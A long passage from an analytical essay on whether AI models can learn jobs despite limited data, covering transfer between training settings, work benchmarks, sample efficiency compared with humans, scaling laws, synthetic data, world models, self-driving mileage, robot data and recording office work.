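Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks that require many actions in a row, in four simulated settings: a household (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). They used RL to train copies of an 8-billion-weight model from 2024, each in one setting, and tested every copy in all four. Each copy trained for 150 steps, so its score in an unfamiliar setting can be compared with that of the copy trained there. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with each copy's score in its own training setting in bold.

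| Trained in | Household | Shop | Puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Puzzle | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training in one setting raised the model's score there by at least 20 points but lowered its scores in all the others. Household training cut the laboratory score from 18% to 10%, even though both settings involve similar actions, such as picking up objects and opening containers. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different starting model and three settings, four of the six scores outside the training setting fell and two rose slightly.

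Realism did not seem to matter much. Training on the abstract puzzle lowered scores in other settings less than training on the lifelike household did, which counts against the suggestion by Mehta and colleagues that realistic workflows help skills to spread. Liu and colleagues think it matters more how much information the agent has to sort through and how long it has to plan. To test the first idea, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to some of the training tasks, and this reduced the losses. With the starting model in the table, shop training then raised the household score to 25.8%, above its starting level, but the other eight scores outside the training setting stayed below theirs. Because they studied only four settings, they call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

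A small amount of data from a domain can also help a model keep its skill there when it is later trained on something else. Before RL, the researchers had fine-tuned the model in the table on examples from the household, the shop and the laboratory. Puzzle training then reduced its shop score by only 11%, compared with 56% for a model without this fine-tuning. The examples didn't include the puzzle, and shop training lowered the fine-tuned model's puzzle score by 36%, while the other model's rose by 2%. If larger models behave the same way, a developer would need at least some examples from every kind of work it cared about, though perhaps not many.

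These results closely fit Ord's account of the Atari system, and they show that pretraining doesn't always prevent the problem. But they come from training in a single setting, which no frontier developer would do on purpose. They can't refute Amodei's prediction, which is about models trained in a great many settings at once.

### Whole jobs and simulated businesses

All of these tests are much smaller than a job, but several other benchmarks are designed to be closer to real work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers completed for paying clients. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's reports, spreadsheets and other documents with an expert's. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

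A good score on any of these benchmarks would show that a model can do the work, but it would be evidence of transfer only if the developer hadn't trained the model on something similar. That is doubtful for GDPval, because its tasks resemble the polished documents that Mercor and Surge hire professionals to produce. A developer could also fairly easily build practice versions of a vending business or the simulated start-ups in *YC-Bench*. Freelance projects are harder to prepare for because they vary so much, but developers would still have reason to train on common types such as product videos or data dashboards.

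On the computing and mathematics section of Agents' Last Exam, the TEV team found that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 28% of tasks per attempt and Claude Fable 5 solved 29%. With partial credit, their average scores were 62% and 58%, so they often did much of a task without finishing it. Given five attempts at each task, Astra still solved only 28% and Fable 5 solved 33%. Training data are most plentiful in computing, so a lack of transfer from other fields is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

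Ten frontier models from three companies each solved 38% of that section's mathematics and science tasks at least once in five attempts. Because the scores are identical, the remaining tasks may share an obstacle, possibly very strict grading. The 27-billion-weight model solved 25% of the mathematics and science tasks before training and 50% afterwards, more than any of the frontier models. This group appears to have only eight tasks, so the model led by one task. It had no such tailored practice for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solved 10% of tasks per attempt and Claude Opus 5 solved 52%.

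## Whether the gap in sample efficiency can be closed

If skills carry over poorly from one kind of work to another, a model needs separate training data for each kind. The amount depends on its sample efficiency, and people are far better than models at learning from little data. If a model could learn as efficiently as people do, the few records that exist for many jobs might be enough.

### How large the gap is

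In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and estimates that this comes to some 200 million tokens by adulthood. The arithmetic is about right, since 18 years with 16 waking hours a day gives 105,000 hours and 210 million words. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times the human total. Most of his range gives a smaller ratio. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion, and a million at 200 trillion. For the 20 trillion tokens that NVIDIA used, it is 100,000.

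None of these ratios measures sample efficiency exactly, because the model and the person end up knowing different things. The model also learns organic chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages. A fair comparison would use the amount of data each needs to reach the same level at the same skill, which nobody knows for most jobs. But it would still show a large gap, because a model trained on only 200 million tokens is nowhere near as good as an educated adult at anything.

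*Baby Scale* (2026), which trains small language models on what individual children hear, suggests that the gap has several causes, including the models' design, how they are trained and the kind of language they learn from. Some of these causes would be much easier to remove than others.

### Evolution and the senses

One objection to the comparison is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store the results. He says it is three gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, since three billion letters at two bits each take up only about 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but each person still has to do the learning.

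That reply rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a model's weights, but a short set of instructions, such as those for curiosity, can still help a lot. DeepMind's Agent57, a program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. One was Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring anything. Agent57 needed far more practice than a person, so curiosity alone doesn't close the gap. But researchers may be able to find evolution's other contributions if they are just as compact.

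Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch things. Patel thinks that counting the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still well below a frontier model's. Counting bits instead puts the child ahead. Measurements of guinea pig eyes suggest that each fibre in the human optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. With a million fibres per eye and a small allowance for what the second eye adds, a child's eyes would send about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits to the brain by the age of 12. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits per token, holds about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, a fifteenth as much. However, much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it helps a child learn to reason.

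People who are blind or deaf from birth are a better test. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet blind people are about as capable as anyone else except where sight matters. This is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on a huge volume of visual data. The senses may still matter, because a blind child touches objects, moves around and hears words in the situations they describe. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no measurement, and a child who grows up among fluent signers may take in a lot of language.

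### What people know before they start

An adult learning a new skill also brings years of experience. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a game without instructions in which players fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

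| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as enemies as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
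| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues hidden, people took about 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

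They could not compare people with an AI on this game because it was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after a redraw hid what the objects were. An agent that sought out novelty needed about 4 million on either version. By that count, people were about 1,300 times as efficient as the agent on the original version and about 600 times on the redrawn one, where they could still use some of their other knowledge.

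The experiment helps explain why an agent that starts from nothing performs so poorly compared with a person. It explains less about language models, whose training already covers what keys and ladders are for. Patel says of later training that even a pretrained model needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't. He offers no measurement, and developers may hire hundreds of experts because they want a model to perform reliably for millions of customers. Still, people's prior knowledge doesn't easily explain their advantage over a model trained on most of the internet.

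### What larger models could save

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse does about as much as a weight, which is very uncertain, models might become more sample-efficient just by being made larger.

The usual way to estimate the effect is a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

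*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. Researchers fit *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to the results of many training runs.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a small shift from data to weights would neither help nor hurt, which happens when

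*a* × *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> = *b* × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

At that point the size term, *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup>, is *b*/*a* times the data term, so together they equal (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>. With unlimited weights the size term would disappear, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + *b*/*a* without raising the loss. The developer could then reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

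(1 + *b*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>

The published exponents are *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, which give about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that its result matched the data poorly. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) sets both exponents to 0.3527, which also gives 7.1. The table shows the savings from more modest increases in size.

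| Increase in weights | Data saved, published exponents | Data saved, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times (to 100 trillion, from Patel's figure) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Patel is therefore right that growth alone would save a factor of roughly ten at most, far less than 50,000. But this assumes that the developer starts from the most efficient mix of weights and data, about 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. If a developer starts from 2,000 tokens per weight, the corrected exponents give a saving of a factor of about 150. Much of that saving only makes up for having chosen a small model, and it is still far less than 50,000.

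The result also depends on the formula's assumption that size and data have independent effects. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found in *Skaling* (2026) that the formula errs when a model is very large or very small for its data. They let size and data interact by raising the sum of the two terms to a further power. With this change, the saving from unlimited weights falls from about 14 times to 7.7 on one large set of training runs, and from about 8 to 2.7 on another. The interaction was much weaker in the original Chinchilla measurements.

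Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, show that the advice to use 20 tokens per weight holds despite fairly large errors in the inputs. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation grows between the models used to fit it and the models it is applied to. Applying it to unlimited weights is the most extreme extrapolation.

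The formula describes only one way of training, in which a model trains once on fresh text. It doesn't cover repeated training on the same text, artificial data or learning by trial and error, and it can't predict how a different learning algorithm would behave. The formula supports Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve from current models, but it doesn't show how far researchers could move the models' curve by changing how they train them.

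### Getting more from the same text

Researchers have only recently had much reason to try to close the gap. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel's adult has encountered.

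When text is limited, a model can be trained on it repeatedly, but after too many passes it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Making the model larger didn't solve this, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Penalising large weights 30 times more strongly than usual did help, because it discourages memorising. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination, even with unlimited computation. Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one, but a single small model trained to imitate them kept 83% of the benefit.

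In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) explain mathematically why averaging helps. Models trained too many times on the same text make somewhat different errors, and averaging cancels part of the error. The developer can therefore train for longer before the results get worse.

A developer can also have a model rewrite the training text, for example by turning a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites. The new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion weights. It also beat the rewriter, so a model can learn more from rewritten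 text than the rewriter had learned.

Estimates of the data saved by rewriting vary widely. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the gain from simple rephrasing levelled off at 1.48 times, with 32 versions of each document. Joining the versions into one long document, or adding explanations to the original, raised the gain to as much as 1.80 times. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a gain of 5.2 times, but compares its method with plain repetition, which is easier to beat.

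With a fixed collection of text, extra computation lowers the loss only up to a point. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how far the loss can fall before the returns level off. Paraphrasing the text worked better for small models with little data, while repeating it worked better for larger models with more data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that models still need original web pages, as well as synthetic text, for common sense and variety of language.

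Some researchers have tried training models first on data that contains no text. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change together according to a hidden rule, and a program can generate endless examples. Earlier work reported that a model learned language faster if it first practised predicting such grids. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement, but it disappeared with a different method of setting the model's starting weights. With the same total computation, practice on artificial data never beat training on natural text alone, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

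The artificial practice did help when it was added to normal training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text. A child hears roughly that much language, so the idea may have some bearing on how people learn. The benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens, which is very little text for a developer.

None of these methods fills a gap in coverage, such as the missing record of how founders choose a product.

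### Practice inside a world model

Learning from simulated practice may help more where real attempts are scarce. An agent can practise in a world model instead of the real setting. A world model is a simulator trained on records of real behaviour to predict what will follow from an action.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built in 2025, learned Minecraft this way from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Its world model learned to predict what the screen would show next, and the agent then practised inside those predictions. The rewards came from labels in the recordings that marked when players collected particular items. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without playing the real game during training. It clearly outperformed earlier agents that had learned by copying people, using 100 times as much data. The world model could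 also learn most of what the controls do from just 100 hours of recordings that included the key presses.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses its world model to plan as well. Before acting, it predicts the results of several possible moves and explores the most promising ones further. It also goes back over old experience with its latest world model, so it can learn from the same attempt several times. After the equivalent of about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, its median score was 1.29. The table shows some of its best and worst results.

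| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

It did best in games that require quick reactions and award points often. It failed mostly in games where the player has to plan far ahead or explore for a long time before scoring. In those games, an agent can learn to predict the screen fairly well without learning what to aim for, because it has hardly ever seen a reward. A person who sees a key and a door on the same screen guesses that the key opens the door. The results of Dubey and colleagues suggest that such guesses account for much of the human advantage, and a pretrained language model might be able to supply them.

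Neither system learned anything close to a job. Minecraft and Atari games have fixed rules, and a program can check exactly when the player has succeeded. AI companies have also had little need for world models in programming, where running the real code takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting the result. Nobody has yet built a world model that covers as many subjects as a language model does.

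### Paying for data with computing power

Some people conclude from this research that the gap has several causes, including people's rich prior knowledge, large brains, useful innate rewards and habit of learning from imagined events, and that it isn't due to a mysterious missing algorithm. On this view, AI developers could add rough equivalents of all these, but would mostly need more computation to do so.

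The evidence fits the second part of this view quite well. EfficientZero V2 simulates many moves for each one it makes, and averaging eight models requires training all eight. When the model that rewrites the training text is as large as the model trained on it, writing a token takes about two-thirds as much computation as training on it. One exception is a stronger penalty on large weights, which adds almost no computation once researchers have found the right setting. Training on cellular automata also seemed to save both data and computation, but it no longer did when Stern and colleagues tested it against a better baseline.

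The evidence for the first part is much weaker, because the measured data savings are small compared with the gap. Averaging and stronger penalties gave a 5.17-fold saving, and longer rewritten documents gave a 1.80-fold saving. Nobody has shown that the two can be multiplied, but if they could, the total saving would be about ninefold. That would reduce NVIDIA's 20 trillion tokens to about 2 trillion, which is still 10,000 times what a person hears and reads. World models appear to save more, but those results come from games.

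Byrnes objects to comparing some of these methods with human learning. He imagines someone showing that AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself, needed a real simulator for only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally. He would still count all 40 million games when asking how efficiently it learned, because a person who replays a chess game in her mind mostly can't attend to anything else, so imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it. He accepts that a brain could in principle be efficient just because it is huge, but he thinks the biological evidence points to a different kind of algorithm.

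Byrnes's objection is convincing as a point about the brain. If people get by with little real experience and little imagined experience, they aren't using a method that needs millions of imagined games. But a company with few records only needs a method that uses little real data. If a model could learn a job from 100 real examples and a million imagined ones, the data shortage for that job would be over, whether or not the model learned as a brain does. The objection matters more for how much hardware AGI will need, and so for how many groups could build it.

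### Better algorithms or better data

The usual measures of past progress don't show whether the gap is already closing, because they don't separate better learning from better data. Patel credits better data with most of the improvement.

The rewriting experiments show how large that effect can be. Roberts and colleagues trained two models of the same size with the same total computation, one on ordinary web pages and the other only on rewritten ones. They measured loss in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. Rewriting cut the loss from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. This would count as a big advance in software on the usual measure, even though the learning algorithm hadn't changed. The rewriter was an outside model trained on much better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so the rewritten pages probably contained some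 of what it had learned.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, crediting data for a gain that a better training method can provide. The improvement that earlier researchers credited to cellular automata disappeared once Stern and colleagues chose better starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* achieved its 5.17-fold saving with the same 200 million tokens, so better methods can raise sample efficiency when researchers aim for it.

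Patel's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can say what share of recent progress came from data. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues left most of the past gain unexplained, so they don't settle the question. If Patel is right, the trend gives little reason to expect the gap to close soon. But the trend doesn't prove that closing the gap would be hard, because developers had little reason to work on the problem while text was easy to get.

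### Learning from the prompt

Models can already learn some things from very few examples through in-context learning. A frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use new software after reading the instructions once. This works because the model has learned most of what it needs during pretraining, much as a child who knows about horses can learn what a zebra is from one picture.

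ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to this. The player faces unfamiliar interactive games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models.

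Within six months, models went from almost complete failure to solving much of a test designed around unfamiliar problems. Patel wrote in June, before most of this improvement. The improvement counts against any claim that language models can't learn new games from a little experience, which the agents of 2018 were very bad at.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, so part of the score could reflect ordinary practice. With different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the prompt, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day, so keeping good notes seems to matter a lot. That gives some support to the participant who told Byrnes that a model could build up new concepts by writing explanations for itself, although the rules of a small game are much simpler than linear algebra.

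The games also give quick feedback and have definite goals, unlike running a company. And the model's weights don't change, so whatever it learns has to fit in the prompt or in notes it can reread. An employee who has spent a year at a company, by contrast, knows thousands of small things that she never wrote down.

To make such learning permanent, developers would have to keep updating the model's weights while it is in use, an approach called continual learning. New training often erases old skills. In experiments by Stern and colleagues, models trained first on artificial data lost what they had learned from it when they were then trained on ordinary text. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented this. A model that learned while in use might likewise have to keep training on its older skills, which would require more computation and continued access to the old data.

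## Whether real-world data can be gathered or simulated

Better learning methods reduce the amount of real data a model needs, but none has eliminated the need for it. A model that will drive a car, tidy a kitchen or choose experiments needs records of those activities, or a simulator good enough to replace them. The records may be costly, because somebody has to pay for the cars, robots or working hours that produce them. A company may hold them but refuse to share them. Or they may not exist until someone acts and waits for the result. Money can buy costly data and may persuade a company to share what it holds, but it can't shorten the wait for a result that depends on how fast a disease progresses.

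### How much driving it takes

Driving is one of the easier physical skills to collect data on. A car with cameras records its own trips, most mistakes show within seconds, and a crash is clearly bad. Even so, collecting the data has taken a long time. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million, which it compared to more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. The fleet is therefore adding about 50 million miles a quarter to a total that is already far more practice than a teenager needs, since a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours.

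Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, and average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that a federal regulator requires, and it publishes the data for others to check. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it counts all injuries but not when it counts serious ones, so the serious-injury comparison may make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

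Tesla has far more recorded driving but much less unsupervised driving. Its customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software while watching the road. Its robotaxis had driven only 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by late July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and just over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but that figure may include supervised miles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

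Electrek reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data, after earlier suggesting 6 billion. Waymo achieved safe unsupervised driving with far fewer miles. The total number of miles is therefore a poor guide to when a system is ready, although the two companies also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and drive only in areas the company has chosen.

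Tesla's safety record is harder to judge. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, even with safety monitors on board. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash over the same distance, but the comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers would not. Tesla's own first safety report, summarised in *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), claims no injuries in 5 million kilometres up to 18 October 2026. The report estimates that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four crashes that set off an airbag.

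If those estimates are right, luck is unlikely to explain the result, since a fleet expected to have four airbag crashes would have none only about 2% of the time. But the distance is too short to show anything about serious injuries. At the human rate in Waymo's data, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 50% chance of covering 5 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) without one. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate, a distance Waymo's cars cover in under four weeks.

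### What more miles add

Waymo's researchers have measured how much additional driving data helps. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of traffic data to predict how the cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers then adapted the models to plan a car's movements and tested them in simulated 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or drove much faster or slower than the human driver had.

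Failures fell steadily as the training computation grew. The ideal number of training examples grew with computation to the power of 0.44, so a hundred times as much computation needed only about 7.6 times as much data. Waymo's fleet now covers about nine times the study's distance every quarter, so the company is unlikely to run short of ordinary driving data. However, the fleet's cars drive themselves, and Baniodeh and colleagues chose to have their model learn only from human drivers. The fleet's recordings may be more useful for studying other road users and finding the software's mistakes.

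In a smaller study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model that learned by imitation improved little after about 20,000 scenes. That result concerns average performance. People drive nearly 5 million miles between serious crashes, so 20,000 short scenes would contain few of the situations that lead to one.

### Simulated traffic

Companies use simulators so that they don't have to wait for rare situations to occur. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) says that the company's software had driven billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads. Waymo's newest simulator is a world model based on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. A simulator trained only on Waymo's recordings would have little data on tornadoes or elephants, because the cars hardly ever encounter them. Genie 3 learned what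 they look like from video, and Waymo trained it further to generate what the car's cameras and lidar would detect.

Engineers can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive, which lets them use recordings from places where Waymo has no cars. Long scenes are harder to simulate because they need more computation and the simulation tends to become less stable over time.

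Waymo does not say how many real miles the simulator has replaced, nor does it compare software trained with and without it. The clearest benefit is that engineers no longer have to wait for a rare event to happen. But even if a simulated elephant looks realistic, the simulated drivers around it may not behave as real ones would. If they don't, the software will learn to expect the wrong reactions, which is a milder version of Reed's objection to simulated markets. Waymo can at least check the simulated reactions against a steady supply of human ones from real traffic.

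### Whether the car's computer is the limit

An essay on sample efficiency, to which Byrnes replied, argues that the cars may also need so many miles because their computers are too small. It puts the memory of Tesla's current computer, Hardware 4, at 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The human brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, more than 4,000 times as many. Larger models need less data, so a small one needs more miles, and eventually no amount of driving can make it more reliable.

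Tesla's previous computer gives the argument some support. Electrek (2026) reports that Musk admitted Hardware 3 can't drive unsupervised because it has only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is how fast a computer can read from memory, and it limits how large a model can be and still react in time. The essay may understate the memory in newer cars. *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD* (Ro, 2026) describes a computer with two chips of 16 gigabytes each, and says Tesla plans to double that memory. But two or four times as much memory makes little difference when the gap is a factor of thousands.

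The Waymo study suggests the opposite. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, at the same training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that extra data matters more than extra size for driving models, because the models must learn uncommon situations. Their largest model had 118 million weights, and 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 270 times as many. If the study's trends continued, a model that large would need about 50 times as much data, or 280 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had driven roughly that distance without a human driver by June 2026, so data could run short before memory does.

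This is a long extrapolation. The study's models were also told where everything was instead of being given camera images, so they did not have to interpret images, which may need much of the memory. But Waymo's cars already have far fewer crashes than human drivers in the cities where they operate, which shows that a computer that fits in a car can be enough to drive safely there. A larger one might still help cars drive safely in unfamiliar places.

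Byrnes doubts that size explains the gap. He says nobody knows how to give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone knew how, he argues, somebody would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He put the chance at perhaps 60%, which is an untested guess, and thought it would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

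### Robots that handle objects

A car can carry passengers while it collects data, but running a robot that can't yet do useful work is purely an expense. A person often has to steer the robot by remote control to record demonstrations, one task at a time. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this as slow and expensive, and consider driving data relatively easy to collect.

Companies have nevertheless started to collect robot data on a similar scale. The start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025, when it announced its model *GEN-0*, that it had 270,000 hours of recorded object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would pass the 447,000 hours in Waymo's study in about 18 weeks. If labour cost $30 an hour, and not counting equipment, 270,000 hours would cost about $8 million. A hundred times as much would cost about $810 million, which a large company could afford.

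Generalist AI also reported that its model's errors in predicting the next movement fell predictably as training data grew. The company stands to gain from this result, and a robot that predicts movements well can still drop a cup. An hour of robot data also covers less of the range of situations the machine will face than an hour of driving data does, because roads follow standard rules and markings, whereas every kitchen has different cupboards and a robot may have to handle thousands of kinds of object.

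The variety of training data may therefore matter more than the number of hours. Physical Intelligence trained *π0.5* (2025) on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The model could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though not reliably. It did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained on data from that home. This is encouraging for household robots, but a mistake in tidying, such as putting a plate in the wrong cupboard, does much less harm than wiring a socket incorrectly.

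Simulation can replace some demonstrations. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, trained a robot arm's controller by trial and error on six simulated tasks, such as lifting a peg and inserting it into a hole. Random movements rarely succeed at such tasks, so a larger model occasionally supplied a direction to move in. Training encouraged the controller to follow that direction but did not dictate how far to move, and the guidance stopped once the controller began to improve steadily. In several tasks, this method more than halved the practice needed.

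The researchers then ran some of the controllers on a real arm without any further training. The controllers coped with clutter, different objects and disturbances. They needed no demonstrations of their own, but the larger model that guided them had learned from a large collection of demonstrations. The tasks were short and mostly involved rigid objects such as cubes and pegs. Cloth, food and tangled cables, which are common in homes, are much harder to simulate.

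### Recording office work

Office work needs much less equipment to record because most of it already happens on a screen. Davidson's figure in the Forethought article, more than 300 years of experience from 1,000 people in four months, is correct if a year means a working year of 2,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, each person would record about 690 hours in four months, for a total of 345 working years.

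American government statistics distinguish nearly 900 occupations, so covering all of them at 1,000 people per occupation would take about 900,000 people. If each received $10,000 to be recorded, the total would be $9 billion, close to what Mechanize's 10,000 years of training tasks would cost at current prices. The $10,000 figure is invented, but the estimate suggests that cost would not rule out the plan.

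Today's methods might need millions of worked examples for each job. Screen recordings of 1,000 people who each finish five distinct tasks a day would provide about 430,000 examples in four months, and recordings of 10,000 people would provide more than 4 million. For common jobs, that might be enough even for an inefficient learner. But the recordings wouldn't show what people were thinking, and someone would still have to judge which tasks they had done well.

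The plan works less well for unusual roles, because there aren't 1,000 people who know how one particular factory schedules its repairs. Davidson accepts that in such cases AI would have to shadow the one person who does, and would gain only four months of experience in four months.

Work with slow results is a bigger problem. If people make decisions at an even rate, the share whose results appear before the recording ends depends on the delay:

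| Time until the result appears | Share visible in 4 months of recording | Share visible in 24 months of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 94% | 99% |
| 1 month | 75% | 96% |
| 3 months | 25% | 88% |
| 18 months | None | 25% |

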